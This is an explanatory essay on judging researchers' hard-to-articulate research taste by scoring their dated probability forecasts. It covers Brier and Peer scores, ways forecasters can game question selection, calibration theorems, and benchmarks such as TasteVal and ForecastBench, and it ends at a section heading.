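# Scoring researchers' advance predictions as a check on research judgment they cannot put into words

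## Research taste, written reasons and the proposal to score predictions

Research taste is the judgment researchers use to choose problems and experiments before anyone knows how they will turn out. People with good taste often cannot explain their choices, which makes it hard for others to decide whether to back them. One proposal is to test their judgment without asking for reasons. Researchers write down what they expect to happen, with probabilities, and someone scores these predictions once the outcomes are known. The idea has roots in economics and machine learning, and some people who work on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) want something similar for their field.

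Suppose an alignment researcher wants to spend a year on probes, small classifiers that use a language model's internal activity to detect deception. The researcher is sure the problem will be solved but can give only partial reasons, saying that the early plots looked clean and the rival approaches feel stuck. Their colleagues are unconvinced, and a year of salary and computing time depends on the decision.

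### Asking for reasons, or trusting the person

The head of the group can ask for a written justification. In AI safety this is usually called a theory of impact, an explicit account of how a piece of research should lead to a good result, such as safer AI. The essay *Have an Unreasonably Specific Story About The Future* makes the case for having one, and describes being unable to imagine even one such story as "a very bad sign". Its example is research into cheaper ways of monitoring AI systems. If companies can get useful work out of systems that fall short of superintelligence, then good monitoring lets them use more capable systems before the danger becomes too great. Companies have to adopt the monitoring for this to matter, and they adopt cheap techniques more readily than expensive ones, so making monitoring cheaper helps. A critic can dispute any step in this argument, for instance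 by doubting that companies take notice of outside research, and the researcher can then fix the argument or change projects.

This seems right as a filter, but it is much weaker as a way of choosing between projects that pass. The same essay says that talking to friends and family about extinction risk has an entirely sound story, but leaves open whether it is the best use of anyone's time. It also acknowledges that making a story so specific makes it less accurate as a forecast. A coherent story therefore gives the group head little evidence that the probes will work.

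An older complaint about written cases is that they favour people who write well. Robin Hanson (1990), in *Could Gambling Save Science*, argued that academics earn rewards "mainly for telling a good story, rather than for being right". He wrote that even researchers with good records usually have to describe in their grant proposals what they will discover and how, so they do their real exploring in secret. The machine-learning researcher Christian Szegedy has said that most of his research errors came from listening to mentors he respected, and that most of his best work began as ideas that everybody called useless or uninteresting. Chris Olah, who collected that remark, agreed with much of it but warned of survivorship bias, since researchers who ignored their mentors and failed are not around to give advice.

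The other usual response is to trust the person. A grant to the alignment researcher Alex Turner is a fairly pure example. Turner was working on impact measures, ways to keep an AI system from causing large side effects. Oliver Habryka, who recommended the grant, thought this work very unlikely to make much progress on the core problems. *Best reasons for pessimism about impact measures* quotes Habryka as endorsing the process Turner followed, not the direction of the research. But Habryka also relied on other alignment researchers' excitement about the work, and would probably not have recommended the grant without it.

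The difficulty then becomes choosing whom to ask, and the choice matters a good deal. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, measured how often experienced AI safety researchers prefer the same research proposal. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field graded 135 AI-written proposals. Before any discussion, two researchers preferred the same proposal 53% of the time, about what random choice would give. After researchers talked in pairs and revised their judgments, agreement was 49% across all confidence levels and reached 68% only for judgments in which they reported strong confidence.

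Some of this disagreement probably arose because the researchers were comparing proposals written for the same question, and many pairs may have been close in quality. Where a confident judge saw a gap of at least two points on the five-point scale, agreement rose to 83%, though on only 19 comparisons. More seriously, the study measures only agreement and has no data on outcomes, so it cannot show whether the researchers who disagreed with their peers were wrong or ahead of them.

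### Asking for predictions

The third response is to ask the researcher for predictions. Before the year starts, the researcher lists events that the project will bring about or rule out, gives each a probability and dates the list. As results come in, somebody else determines whether each event happened and scores the predictions. The dated predictions, their outcomes and their scores make up the researcher's track record. The researcher doesn't have to explain the reasoning behind any of them. If the researcher's feeling that the early plots looked clean carries information, their probabilities should be more accurate than an outsider's.

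In *Forecasting Research Results*, a talk about predicting social science experiments, the economist Eva Vivalt gave a reason to expect that judgment people cannot explain is sometimes informative. People form beliefs from a wealth of information, which they combine in ways they would find hard to describe. Formal methods often cannot do the same. A typical social programme has at most a handful of studies behind it and hundreds of features that might explain why it worked in one place and failed in another, so a statistical model fitted to those studies would mostly fit noise. When an audience member objected that intuition sometimes points exactly the wrong way, Vivalt said her hunch was that people are right more often than not, and that collecting predictions would show where they are wrong.

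Hanson made an early version of the proposal in a 1990 paper, which he republished in *Social Epistemology* as *Could gambling save science* (1995). He wanted scientists to bet on disputed questions in open markets, and he suggested computing a reputation score from each person's public trades, which might one day rival publication counts as a measure of reputation. He traced this kind of bet back to about 1651, when chemical physicians, shut out of the medical schools, bet the established doctors 300 florins on a trial in which several hundred patients would be divided by lot, each side would treat half, and the funerals on each side would be counted.

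Hanson also gave a living example, Piers Corbyn, a London astrophysicist with an unusual theory of long-term weather cycles that academic meteorologists would not take up. From June 1988 Corbyn bet on the weather against the bookmaker William Hill, which took its odds from the official British weather service. Over one six-month period he made about 25 bets a month and won 80% of them. Hanson asked whether Corbyn had not by then earned a hearing.

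The case shows how hard it is to interpret such a record. Hanson put the probability of doing this well by luck between one in 200 and one in 10²⁰, depending on how independent the bets were. A run of mild weeks can win many bets at once. Hanson also picked Corbyn out because he was winning, and a one-in-200 result is less impressive if a few hundred people have been trying.

*Predict science to improve science* (DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt, 2019), published in *Science*, dropped the betting and called for researchers to routinely collect predictions of experimental results before the results exist. Two of its three reasons have little to do with taste. Recorded predictions show how surprising a result is, and they make a null result more interesting when experts had expected an effect. The third reason comes close to the case of the probes. In the paper's invented example, a team is helping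 a city recruit a more diverse police force and has a dozen ideas but a sample large enough to test only three. Because its members have recorded their forecasts for years, the team knows who tends to be right, gives those people's predictions more weight, and drops the ideas that look unlikely to work. The example covers the whole scheme, including the step that matters most for a research lead, using past accuracy to decide what to try next. The three economists went on to build the Social Science Prediction Platform to collect such forecasts.

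Machine-learning researchers arrived at a similar practice as a way to train taste. Olah's *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) defines taste roughly as the ability to choose good problems, and attributes the difficulty of improving it to slow feedback. Testing an idea properly often takes months, so a researcher learns only a few times a year whether their taste was good. Most of the exercises provide more feedback of lower quality. In one, the researcher writes a list of ideas, has a mentor rate each from 1 to 10, and discusses the ones on which they still differ after reflection. Olah told 80,000 Hours that this was probably the most useful of the exercises (*Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*). But the safety researchers in the TASTE study agreed little with one another, so a single mentor's ratings may teach a student little beyond that mentor's own taste.

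Another of Olah's exercises avoids this problem. A researcher who brainstorms seriously has tens or hundreds of ideas for every one they pursue, and sooner or later other people try some of the rest. Olah advises researchers to notice when this happens and compare the result with what they had expected. This gives them feedback from actual results, without having to run the experiment themselves or rely on a mentor. He did not ask them to write the expectation down beforehand as a probability, and without that record they can misremember it to fit the result. The scoring proposal adds a written, dated probability.

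### What a prediction can be about

The researcher with the probes could make several different kinds of prediction. One is about the result of an experiment, for example that the probe will catch at least 90% of the deceptive answers in a test set the researcher has put aside. Another is that a finding will hold up when a second group tests it with its own data. The researcher could also predict that the project will prove valuable, for example that in four years other alignment researchers will think the year was well spent.

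Vivalt distinguished predicting experimental results from predicting replication when she compared her platform, which mainly collects predicted effect sizes, with projects that collect predictions about whether published claims will replicate. Alignment researchers seem to want predictions of value most. In *How to make prediction markets useful for alignment work*, an alignment researcher lists the questions that guide their daily work, including which recent interpretability papers (studies of what goes on inside AI models) will look correct and valuable a year or two later. The researcher complains that existing markets on AI are mostly about when AI will reach various capabilities, which hardly helps anyone decide what to work on day to day.

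Predictions about experimental results are the easiest to settle, because the test produces a number on a known date and there is little to dispute if the researcher fixed the threshold in advance. Predictions about replication are harder, because somebody has to pay for a second study and people can dispute whether it was close enough to the first. Predictions about the value of research are the hardest. In reply to the post on alignment markets, one commenter offered to judge in four years whether various approaches had produced important results, and to ask respected researchers for advice where the answer was not obvious. This rule is workable, but it means that other people's taste decides whether a prediction about taste was right.

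### How the scoring works

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 assigned to a yes-or-no question. The most common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. Each outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and the score is the average squared difference between the forecasts and the outcomes. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

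The squaring is there for a reason. Suppose the researcher believes an event has probability *p* and states *q*. The score they should expect is:

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *q*² − 2*pq* + *p*

= (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The term *p*(1 − *p*) does not depend on what the researcher states. The other term is smallest, at zero, when *q* equals *p*, so researchers get their best expected score by stating what they believe. A formula with this property is called a proper scoring rule. The property would be lost if the gap were not squared. A researcher who believed 70% would then expect a score of 0.42 from stating 70% and a better score, 0.30, from stating 100%, and would learn to exaggerate.

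Here is how four predictions about the probes might come out, using invented numbers. The base rate is how often the predicted outcome occurred in comparable past projects, and it is the simplest forecast the researcher has to beat.

| Prediction | Researcher | Base rate | Happened? | Researcher's squared gap | Base rate's squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe catches 90% of deceptive answers in the test set | 0.9 | 0.8 | Yes | 0.01 | 0.04 |
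| Probe works on a second model without retraining | 0.7 | 0.4 | No | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Another group gets the same result with its own data | 0.6 | 0.5 | Yes | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| An AI company adopts the method within the year | 0.2 | 0.1 | No | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| **Brier score (average)** | | | | **0.175** | **0.115** |

The researcher comfortably beat 0.25 but still did worse than someone who knew nothing about the project and looked up the base rates. Nearly all the damage comes from the prediction about the second model. If the probe had worked there, the researcher would have scored 0.075 and the base rates 0.165. Four predictions are far too few to judge anyone by, since a different result in one experiment would have reversed the ranking.

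The Brier score also combines two abilities that a research lead will want to distinguish, calibration and discrimination. A forecaster is well calibrated if stated probabilities match frequencies, so that about 70% of the things given a 70% probability happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that do not. If 30% of a set of projects succeed, a forecaster who gives every project a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21, but the forecasts do not help the lead choose between projects. Another forecaster, who gives 60% to every project that succeeds and 40% to every project that fails, is badly calibrated, since the true frequencies are 100% and 0%, but ranks the projects perfectly and gets a better score of 0.16. The lead can correct probabilities that are consistently too close to 50%, but cannot correct a forecaster's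 inability to tell good projects from bad, and telling them apart is most of what people mean by taste.

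## Choosing what researchers should predict

The researcher with the probes could score very well by predicting things that have little to do with research taste, such as how long the computing jobs will take. A research lead needs questions that someone with good taste would answer better than an equally clever person without it.

*TastyBench*, a project to measure research taste in language models, divides taste into a strategic part, choosing which problem to work on, and a tactical part, choosing how to approach it. Deciding whether to fund a year of work on probes is strategic. Most predictions that can be checked within weeks are about tactics.

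### Four forms of question

| Form | Example | When somebody can settle it | How close it is to choosing a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical result | The probe will catch 93% of the deceptive answers | Days or weeks | Far, since the problem is already fixed |
| Yes-or-no threshold | The probe will catch at least 90% | Days or weeks | Far, unless the group will stop the project below 90% |
| Which of two ideas will work better | The probe will catch more than a second model that reads the answers | Weeks or months, once somebody has tried both | Closer, since choosing means comparing |
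| Whether people will judge the project worthwhile | In four years, three named researchers will call the year well spent | Years | Closest |

The outcome of a threshold question depends heavily on where the researcher sets the threshold. A probe that catches 89% of the answers and one that catches 40% both fail a 90% test. Predicting the percentage itself preserves the difference between them. An experiment that misses its threshold can still be informative. In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), AI reviewers examined small experiments proposed by AI agents and found the evidence informative in half of the sound experiments that missed their thresholds.

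Predicting which of two ideas will work better is closer to what a research lead does, because funding one project usually means turning down another. Comparisons also cancel out surprises that affect both ideas, such as a test set that is harder than expected. But somebody has to try both ideas, because nobody can score the prediction if the group drops one.

### Why a good forecaster can choose badly

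Suppose the lead can fund one of two projects that cost the same. Project A has a 0.1 probability of success and is worth 100 if it succeeds. Project B has a 0.9 probability of success and is worth 5 if it succeeds. Failure is worth nothing. A perfectly informed researcher states exactly these probabilities, so the expected Brier score for each project is *p*(1 − *p*), or 0.09.

| | Project A | Project B |
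|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Value of success | 100 | 5 |
| Expected value | 10 | 4.5 |
| Expected Brier score | 0.09 | 0.09 |

A is worth more than twice as much as B on average, but the lead could not learn this from the scores because the Brier score does not include the value of success.

A better forecaster can even choose the worse project. Two researchers might both be right about B but wrong about A. The cautious one gives A a 4% chance and expects a score of 0.0936 on it, which is almost the best possible. The enthusiast gives A a 30% chance and expects 0.13. But the cautious researcher values A at 4, so she picks B and gives up 5.5 in expected value, while the enthusiast picks A. The choice changes only when the stated probability for A crosses 4.5%, and the Brier score gives no extra weight to errors that cross that threshold.

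Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, describes the same gap between accuracy and payoff in finance. In his example, a trader says the market will probably rise but bets on a fall, because a fall is less likely but could be enormous. Taleb argues that yes-or-no forecasts are a worse guide to payoffs when rare, extreme outcomes account for much of the total. This may well apply to research if a few projects produce most of the value, but Taleb's argument is based on mathematics and trading, not on researchers' records.

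Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, simulated decisions about protecting crops from frost, using European temperature forecasts for 2021 from a conventional weather model and a machine-learning model. Fifteen days ahead, the two models did about equally well on standard measures. Yet using the machine-learning model instead of the conventional one cut costs by up to 15% when only severe cold damaged the crop, and raised them by up to 11% when milder cold did. Raeth and Ludwig made up the costs, so their result shows that the better model can depend on the decision, but not how often this happens on real farms. The models differed much less in a simulation of selling wind power, where the seller chooses among many levels of output and errors cost about the same at each. A general forecasting score is probably a better guide to many varied decisions than to a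 single grant that depends on one cutoff.

Averaging scores across questions can also hide a forecaster's skill at spotting long shots. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 50 questions that are coin flips and 50 about events that happen 5% of the time. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but can only say 50% on the coin flips scores about 0.125, where lower is better. Another who has no special knowledge of the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the coin flips scores about 0.1. A lead looking for unlikely ideas that work would want the first forecaster, despite the worse average.

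### The value of an unpredictable experiment

People learn little from an experiment if everyone could have predicted its result. Information theory makes this precise. If an experiment has two possible results and one of them has probability *p*, the uncertainty about the result, measured in bits, is:

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

The expected information from the result is 1 bit when *p* is 50%, 0.47 bits at 90% and 0.08 bits at 99%. On average, researchers can learn no more than this from the result about a larger question, such as whether probes are a sound approach. Lower Brier scores are better, and a forecaster who knows *p* expects a score of 0.25 on the 50% experiment, 0.09 on the 90% one and about 0.01 on the 99% one. Researchers who want a good score therefore have a reason to run experiments that teach them little.

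The result researchers predict has to matter as well as be uncertain. *New Evidence, Same Choice* (2026) gives the example of a block pushed across a surface with known friction. The block's mass affects how far it slides, but if it would pass a certain mark whatever its mass, someone who only wants to know whether it will pass has no reason to weigh it. They may need to weigh it if the mark is farther away.

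How long a task will take is also worth predicting. *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, an essay on planning research, considers a project that needs two tasks to succeed. One takes 30 minutes and has a 90% chance of success, and the other takes four hours and has a 40% chance. Starting with the short task saves 0.1 × 240 = 24 minutes on average, because if it fails, the researcher can skip the long one. Starting with the long task saves 0.6 × 30 = 18 minutes, so the short task should come first. But if the long task took only two hours, starting with the short one would save just 12 minutes, and the order should be reversed. Two researchers who give the same probabilities of success could therefore still differ in how well they plan.

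One experiment on AI suggests that accurate beliefs alone are not enough for good choices. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) tested whether better-calibrated beliefs help a model choose its next experiment. They helped only when the system explicitly estimated how much each candidate experiment would reduce its uncertainty and picked the one with the largest estimated reduction. Experienced researchers may make a similar comparison without noticing, but a good Brier score is not evidence that they do.

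### TasteVal: scoring the choices themselves

Another approach is to score what researchers choose to do instead of their forecasts. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) does this for AI models and human experts. It defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret results. The test supplies the problem and measures how well the researcher designs and interprets experiments.

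They wrote eight AI development tasks, such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models, and they keep the details secret so that no model can learn the answers. They published one task that they left out of the test. In it, the researcher has to select 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages, so that a small model trained on the selection predicts new text as well as possible.

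The researcher describes each experiment to a coding agent, which writes and runs the code and reports the numbers without interpreting them. The agent is always Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, so a better programmer has no advantage. A second AI model rejects descriptions so vague that the coding agent would have to make research decisions. Each attempt has 40 hours of computing on a single H100, a chip widely used to train AI models, and the researcher chooses one experiment after another until the time runs out.

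Jaffe and Sherburn measure taste as computing time saved. If the expert needs 20 hours to reach a certain score and a model needs 10, the model's multiplier is 2. They recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and compared the models' work on each task with the best human attempt at that task. Of the 20 models they tested, Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The interval is wide because there are only eight tasks and the multipliers often differ enormously between them. The model led mostly in speed, since its final results, measured from a deliberately weak starting solution, were only 1.14 times as good as the experts'.

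This kind of test comes closer to measuring taste than a forecast does, because it rewards a researcher for choosing the experiments that turn out to help. It is also expensive, at an average of $9,123 in pay and computing per human attempt, or roughly $219,000 for all 24. Each expert made only about one attempt, so the results are weak evidence of which expert has the best taste.

The tasks are also tidier than most research, since each has a fast and reliable measure of progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld that measure on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop was not statistically significant.

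Jaffe and Sherburn call prediction "instrumental" to taste. A researcher who can accurately predict an experiment's result does not need to run it, and can save computing time for experiments whose results are uncertain. They tested this skill separately on 1,173 experiments from 120 of the runs. Models read an experiment's description and the earlier results from the same run, then predicted the experiment's score. Jaffe and Sherburn divided each error by the average change between earlier scores in the run, so an error of 1 means the prediction was off by that average change.

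Predicting that the last score would repeat gave an average error of 0.61. Even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least about 0.21, because retraining the same model with different random numbers changes its score. AI models have closed about half of the gap between those two figures. Their errors have fallen steadily since GPT-4 Turbo, by about 0.05 a year. The multiplier for choosing experiments doubled every 14 months until December 2025, when it began to double every three months. The two scales are too different for a firm conclusion, but the contrast fits the view that prediction is only one part of choosing experiments well.

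Weak evidence also suggests that making predictions helps. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, it often wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping an experiment early. With this change, it used computing time 1.38 times as efficiently, but the confidence interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes no improvement. It also searched the literature more widely, so any improvement may not have come from the predictions.

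TasteVal leaves out the choice that matters most to the lead, which is whether a problem is worth working on. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge this, and to forecast AI progress from their results they have to assume that skill at picking problems improves at the same rate as the skills they measured. Testing that skill directly would mean letting researchers choose their own problems and then judging what each choice was worth, which could again take years.

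### A rule for the mix

A sensible rule is to take each decision the lead will have to make and, among the questions whose answers could change it, choose the one that will be settled soonest. Suppose the lead will decide after three months whether to continue with the probes. If the group would stop when the probe fails on a second model, the researcher should predict the probe's score on that model and the probability that it will pass a fixed threshold. The researcher doesn't need to predict the result of the 90% test on the original model if everyone expects the probe to pass.

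Questions on which the researcher and their colleagues disagree deserve priority, because the researcher cannot show special insight by agreeing with everyone. Similarly, *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) explains that a forecaster in a prediction market can earn a higher return despite a worse Brier score, because the return depends on how much the forecasts improve on the market's price.

Almost all quick questions are about a problem that has already been chosen, so they cannot make up the whole list. The lead should add comparisons between projects that will both go ahead, and at least one dated question per project about whether named judges will find it worthwhile. Researchers should also write down how much they think success would be worth and which project they would fund. In the example of A and B, this would show whether someone picked B because they thought A would fail or because they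 saw little value in A.

For a year's work, a reasonable start would be ten quick questions, three comparisons and two questions about value, though the exact numbers are a matter of judgment. The lead should score each group separately, and keep long shots apart from the rest, so that the quick results do not outweigh everything else. A lead who only wants to know whom to trust to design experiments can rely mostly on the quick questions. Help with choosing problems requires more comparisons and value questions, which take longer to score.

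## Fixing the questions so that forecasters cannot pick easy ones

If the researcher with the probes writes all fifteen questions for the year, their score will depend on both their choice of questions and their understanding of the project. A proper scoring rule encourages them to state an honest probability for every question, but gives them no reason to include hard ones.

### How a weak record can look strong

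Suppose two researchers face the same ten hard questions. One has no idea about any of them, says 50% each time and scores 0.25. The other knows something and averages 0.20. The first researcher then adds ninety predictions that will almost certainly come true, such as that the computing cluster will still be running next week, and correctly gives each of them 99%. The expected score on these is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, so the average over all hundred is:

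(10 × 0.25 + 90 × 0.0099) / 100 = 0.034

The researcher who knew nothing about the hard questions now looks about six times as accurate as the one who did.

Skipping hard questions has the same effect as adding easy ones. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) worked out which questions a forecaster who cares only about their average score should skip. If the average so far is *p*(1 − *p*), any question with a true probability between *p* and 1 − *p* is expected to make it worse, even if the forecaster knows that probability exactly. With an average of 0.09, *p* is 0.1, so the forecaster should answer only when the probability is below 10% or above 90%. With the same average, any forecast between 30% and 70% makes it worse whatever happens, because even the luckier outcome gives a score above 0.3², which is 0.09. Experiments with such uncertain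 outcomes are the ones from which the group would learn most.

People also choose questions for honest reasons. Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017), in *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment*, found that good forecasters tend to answer more questions than bad ones, so the number someone answers is some evidence of skill. This would probably be weaker evidence once researchers knew that a lead was counting their answers.

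A researcher can also make a question easy by moving its threshold. If early runs already show the probe catching 85% of deceptive answers, it is nearly certain to catch at least 60%, and a reader who sees only a correct prediction made with 95% confidence cannot tell that the question was easy.

Splitting one safe claim into many is a riskier way to improve a score, but it usually works. Suppose a researcher has five hard questions, scored at 0.25 each, and is 95% sure that the probe will beat random guessing. If the claim is true, adding it as a single question improves the average from 0.25 to 0.209, while asking it about twenty near-identical test sets, which will all come out the same way, improves the average to 0.052. One time in twenty the claim is false, all twenty predictions fail together and the average worsens to 0.77.

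Forecasters who publish only their correct predictions can look accurate without any skill. Five yes-or-no questions have 32 possible sets of answers, so someone who gives a different set to each of 32 colleagues will have one set that is entirely correct.

Finally, the author can word a question so that they decide the outcome. "The method will prove useful" comes true if the author says so, and "we will submit a paper by June" comes true if the author submits something. Ambiguity also gives the author an excuse to discard a wrong prediction. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, reports that about 8% of questions on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, are annulled because of ambiguity or other problems, even though staff curate them. A researcher who could choose which 8% of their own questions to annul could remove most of their mistakes.

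### Passing a test without knowing anything

A calibration check will not detect the padding in the padded record. The researcher gave 99% to ninety predictions and 50% to the other ten. If about 89 of the ninety and five of the ten came true, the calibration is excellent.

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved something much stronger, which is that a forecaster can become well calibrated without knowing anything about the subject. Their forecaster states a probability of rain every day, choosing from a fixed list such as 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, and learns the outcome before making the next forecast. After *t* days the calibration score is:

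*C* = Σ (*n*ₚ / *t*) × (*r*ₚ − *p*)²

Here *n*ₚ is the number of days on which the forecaster said *p*, *r*ₚ is the share of those days on which it rained, and the sum runs over every *p* on the list. A perfect score is zero. For any ε > 0, some method brings *C* below ε in the long run with probability above 1 − ε, whatever the weather does. The method uses only past forecasts and past weather, and no meteorology.

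The forecaster has to choose forecasts partly at random. Otherwise an opponent who controlled the weather could make it rain whenever the forecast was 50% or lower and keep it dry whenever it was higher. The theorem holds even if this opponent can react to all earlier forecasts, as long as the opponent can't see today's random draw in advance.

The proof treats forecasting as a game against an opponent who sets the odds for the weather. A forecaster who knew those odds could be almost perfectly calibrated by stating them, rounded to the nearest number on the list. The minimax theorem, a standard result about games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, guarantees that a forecaster who doesn't know the odds can do as well with a single randomised method.

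Economists then asked whether a better test would expose an ignorant forecaster. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) reviews the answers, which are mostly discouraging. Alvaro Sandroni proved that if a test gives its verdict after a fixed number of forecasts, and someone who states the true probabilities will pass it with a probability of at least 1 − ε, then someone who knows only the test can pass it with the same probability. Using many tests at once doesn't solve the problem, since *Any Inspection is Manipulable* (Lehrer, 2001) showed that a forecaster who knows the whole list can pass them all. Keeping the test secret doesn't solve it either, because the forecaster can prepare for a random draw from the possible tests. Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni, and then Eran Shmaya, extended the result to tests with no fixed end, as long as the tester looks only at forecasts the person actually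 made.

The ways around these results all involve a compromise. Olszewski and Sandroni's *A nonmanipulable test* (2009) constructs a test that an ignorant forecaster cannot reliably pass, but the tester needs the forecaster's complete method, including what it would have predicted after events that never happened. Researchers who cannot explain their taste cannot provide such a method. Lance Fortnow and Vohra designed a test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers, so faking knowledge might take too much computation to be practical.

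Comparing forecasters works better. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein showed that if one of two experts knows the true probabilities, a simple comparison of their records can identify that expert within a fixed time and with any desired reliability. But Olszewski and Sandroni found that if neither expert knows the probabilities, both can still produce forecasts that pass. So a lead can learn from a comparison which forecaster is better without learning whether either is good.

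The strategy in these proofs needs a long series of forecasts with prompt outcomes. Nobody can use it on fifteen questions a year, so a research lead need not worry much about it. Still, calibration alone is not evidence of knowledge, so Foster and Hart (2023), in *Calibeating*, recommend testing expertise by the Brier score, which also reflects discrimination.

As the padded record shows, a Brier score also needs something to compare it with. A score of 0.20 is excellent if the questions were nearly coin flips and poor if most of them were obvious. Foster and Vohra conclude that proper scoring rules are good for comparing two forecasters but cannot validate one forecaster alone, because nobody knows what score the true probabilities would have received. The comparison is fair only if both forecasters answered the same questions.

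### Taking the choice away from the forecaster

The simplest defence is to have someone other than the researcher write the questions. That person can set each threshold where the researcher's colleagues are evenly split, and merge questions whose answers are bound to match. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a milder alternative to merging, in which tournament organisers give less weight to questions that are highly correlated with others.

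People may forecast worse when they cannot choose their questions. *Effects of Choice Restriction on Accuracy and User Experience* (2021) tested this with questions about economics, politics and conflict. In one experiment, all 307 participants received the three questions they had ranked highest, but half believed that the selection was random. In the other, 270 people either picked three questions from menus of up to 25 or had no choice. Neither experiment found a difference in accuracy, although people with no choice reported knowing less about their topics than those who picked from the larger menus. The participants were novices who may not have known where their strengths lay. A specialist in probes does know their own strengths, so assigning questions could well reduce accuracy more in research.

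The person who writes the list also needs to understand the project, and may have interests of their own. In the forum discussion *Superforecasters learning to choose easier questions*, a commenter points out that a forecasting firm could build its reputation by asking questions that look harder than they are. A lead who has already decided to fund the probes faces a similar temptation.

Drawing questions at random from all the organisation's projects prevents forecasters from picking easy ones. If the organisation will run forty projects this year, the lead can draw ten and ask everyone about those. But a researcher's judgment may be specific to their field, so a bad forecast about image recognition is weak evidence about their judgment of probes. Sampling within each researcher's own field is a reasonable compromise, though a small field may not have enough projects.

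ForecastBench, a continuing test of AI forecasting by the Forecasting Research Institute, generates half its questions from templates and published data, which leaves little room for anyone to pick flattering questions. One example, from Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, is whether a swimmer will still hold a world record in a month. This method is harder to apply to research, because few results come in tables that a template could use.

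Neither method helps if people can leave questions blank, so answers must be compulsory or blanks must be penalised. According to Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, an AI model must answer 95% of questions to appear on ForecastBench's leaderboard, and the organisers fill any gaps with 50%. This heavily penalises skipping an easy question but doesn't penalise skipping a true coin flip, for which 50% is the best possible answer. Sempere and Lawsen suggest filling gaps with the median of everyone else's forecasts, which also penalises people who see that the median is wrong but leave the question blank. If answers are compulsory, though, a busy researcher with forty questions will probably guess carelessly at many of them.

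### Scoring people against each other

Metaculus now ranks tournament forecasters by a Peer score, which compares each person with everyone else who answered the same question. The score is 100 times the difference between the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened and the average of the other forecasters' logarithms. Suppose three colleagues give the probe a 90%, 60% and 30% chance of working on a second model, and it works. Their Peer scores are about 75, 14 and −90, which add up to zero apart from rounding.

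Padding with easy questions no longer improves a forecaster's score, because everybody gives the cluster a 99% chance of running next week and so everybody's Peer score on that question is zero. The same subtraction works with Brier scores. The two researchers tie on the ninety easy questions, and the one who padded is behind by 0.05 on each of the ten hard ones.

Averaging the differences still lets forecasters gain by skipping some questions, though. If the crowd gives an event 5% and a forecaster knows it won't happen, saying 0% improves on the crowd's Brier score by only 0.0025. Someone who usually beats the crowd by more would lower their average by answering. Metaculus adds up Peer scores instead and counts an unanswered question as zero, so answering raises a forecaster's expected total whenever they expect to beat the crowd, even slightly.

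Adding up the scores creates a different temptation, to copy other forecasters. Suppose two colleagues say 20% and 80%. Whatever happens, one gets a Brier score of 0.04 and the other 0.64, an average of 0.34. A third person who knows nothing and states the midpoint, 50%, beats that average with a score of 0.25. Sempere and Lawsen prove that copying the average forecast is never worse than leaving the question blank under this kind of scoring. Metaculus therefore hides the crowd's forecast at the start of many tournament questions, and a research lead can do the same by collecting everyone's answers before showing any of them.

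When forecasters see a good forecast first, comparing their scores with that forecast's score should measure what they add to it. ForecastBench shows many AI models a prediction market's price before they forecast. Dominus calculated that by August 2026, 442 of 527 entries had scored significantly worse than that price, and none had reliably beaten it once he allowed for the number of comparisons.

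Peer scoring also requires colleagues who will answer the same questions, and in a small field there may be only two or three. When forecasters answer only some of the same questions, ForecastBench adjusts each Brier score for the question's difficulty, which it estimates from market prices or other forecasters' results. Dominus reports that in the institute's simulations, rankings by the adjusted score had a correlation of 0.91 with the forecasters' true skill, compared with 0.81 for the Peer score and 0.64 for the plain Brier score. Bastani and colleagues caution that the ranking becomes less certain as forecasters share fewer questions. Most alignment questions have no market price, so their difficulty would have to be estimated from other forecasters' results.

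The worst effect on a research group may be secrecy. Forecasters who explain their reasoning help their rivals, and Sempere and Lawsen found that eight of the ten leading Metaculus forecasters commented on 16% or fewer of the questions they answered. One forecaster in the top ten told them they had started commenting less because sharing wasn't worthwhile. A lead who ranked colleagues this way could end up with better records but poorer discussion within the group. Scoring the group's combined forecast avoids this, but it doesn't show whose judgment is good.

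Prizes for the top few places also make people exaggerate their forecasts. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a perfect forecaster in a tournament with about 30 others and only five questions. Honest forecasts put this forecaster in the top three 13.5% of the time, and distorting two of them raised that to 17.3%. The advantage from distorting a single forecast shrank considerably after about ten questions. A group that gives one fellowship for the best score on a handful of predictions creates the same incentive, and would do better to spread the reward in proportion to the scores.

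### Dates, seals and judges

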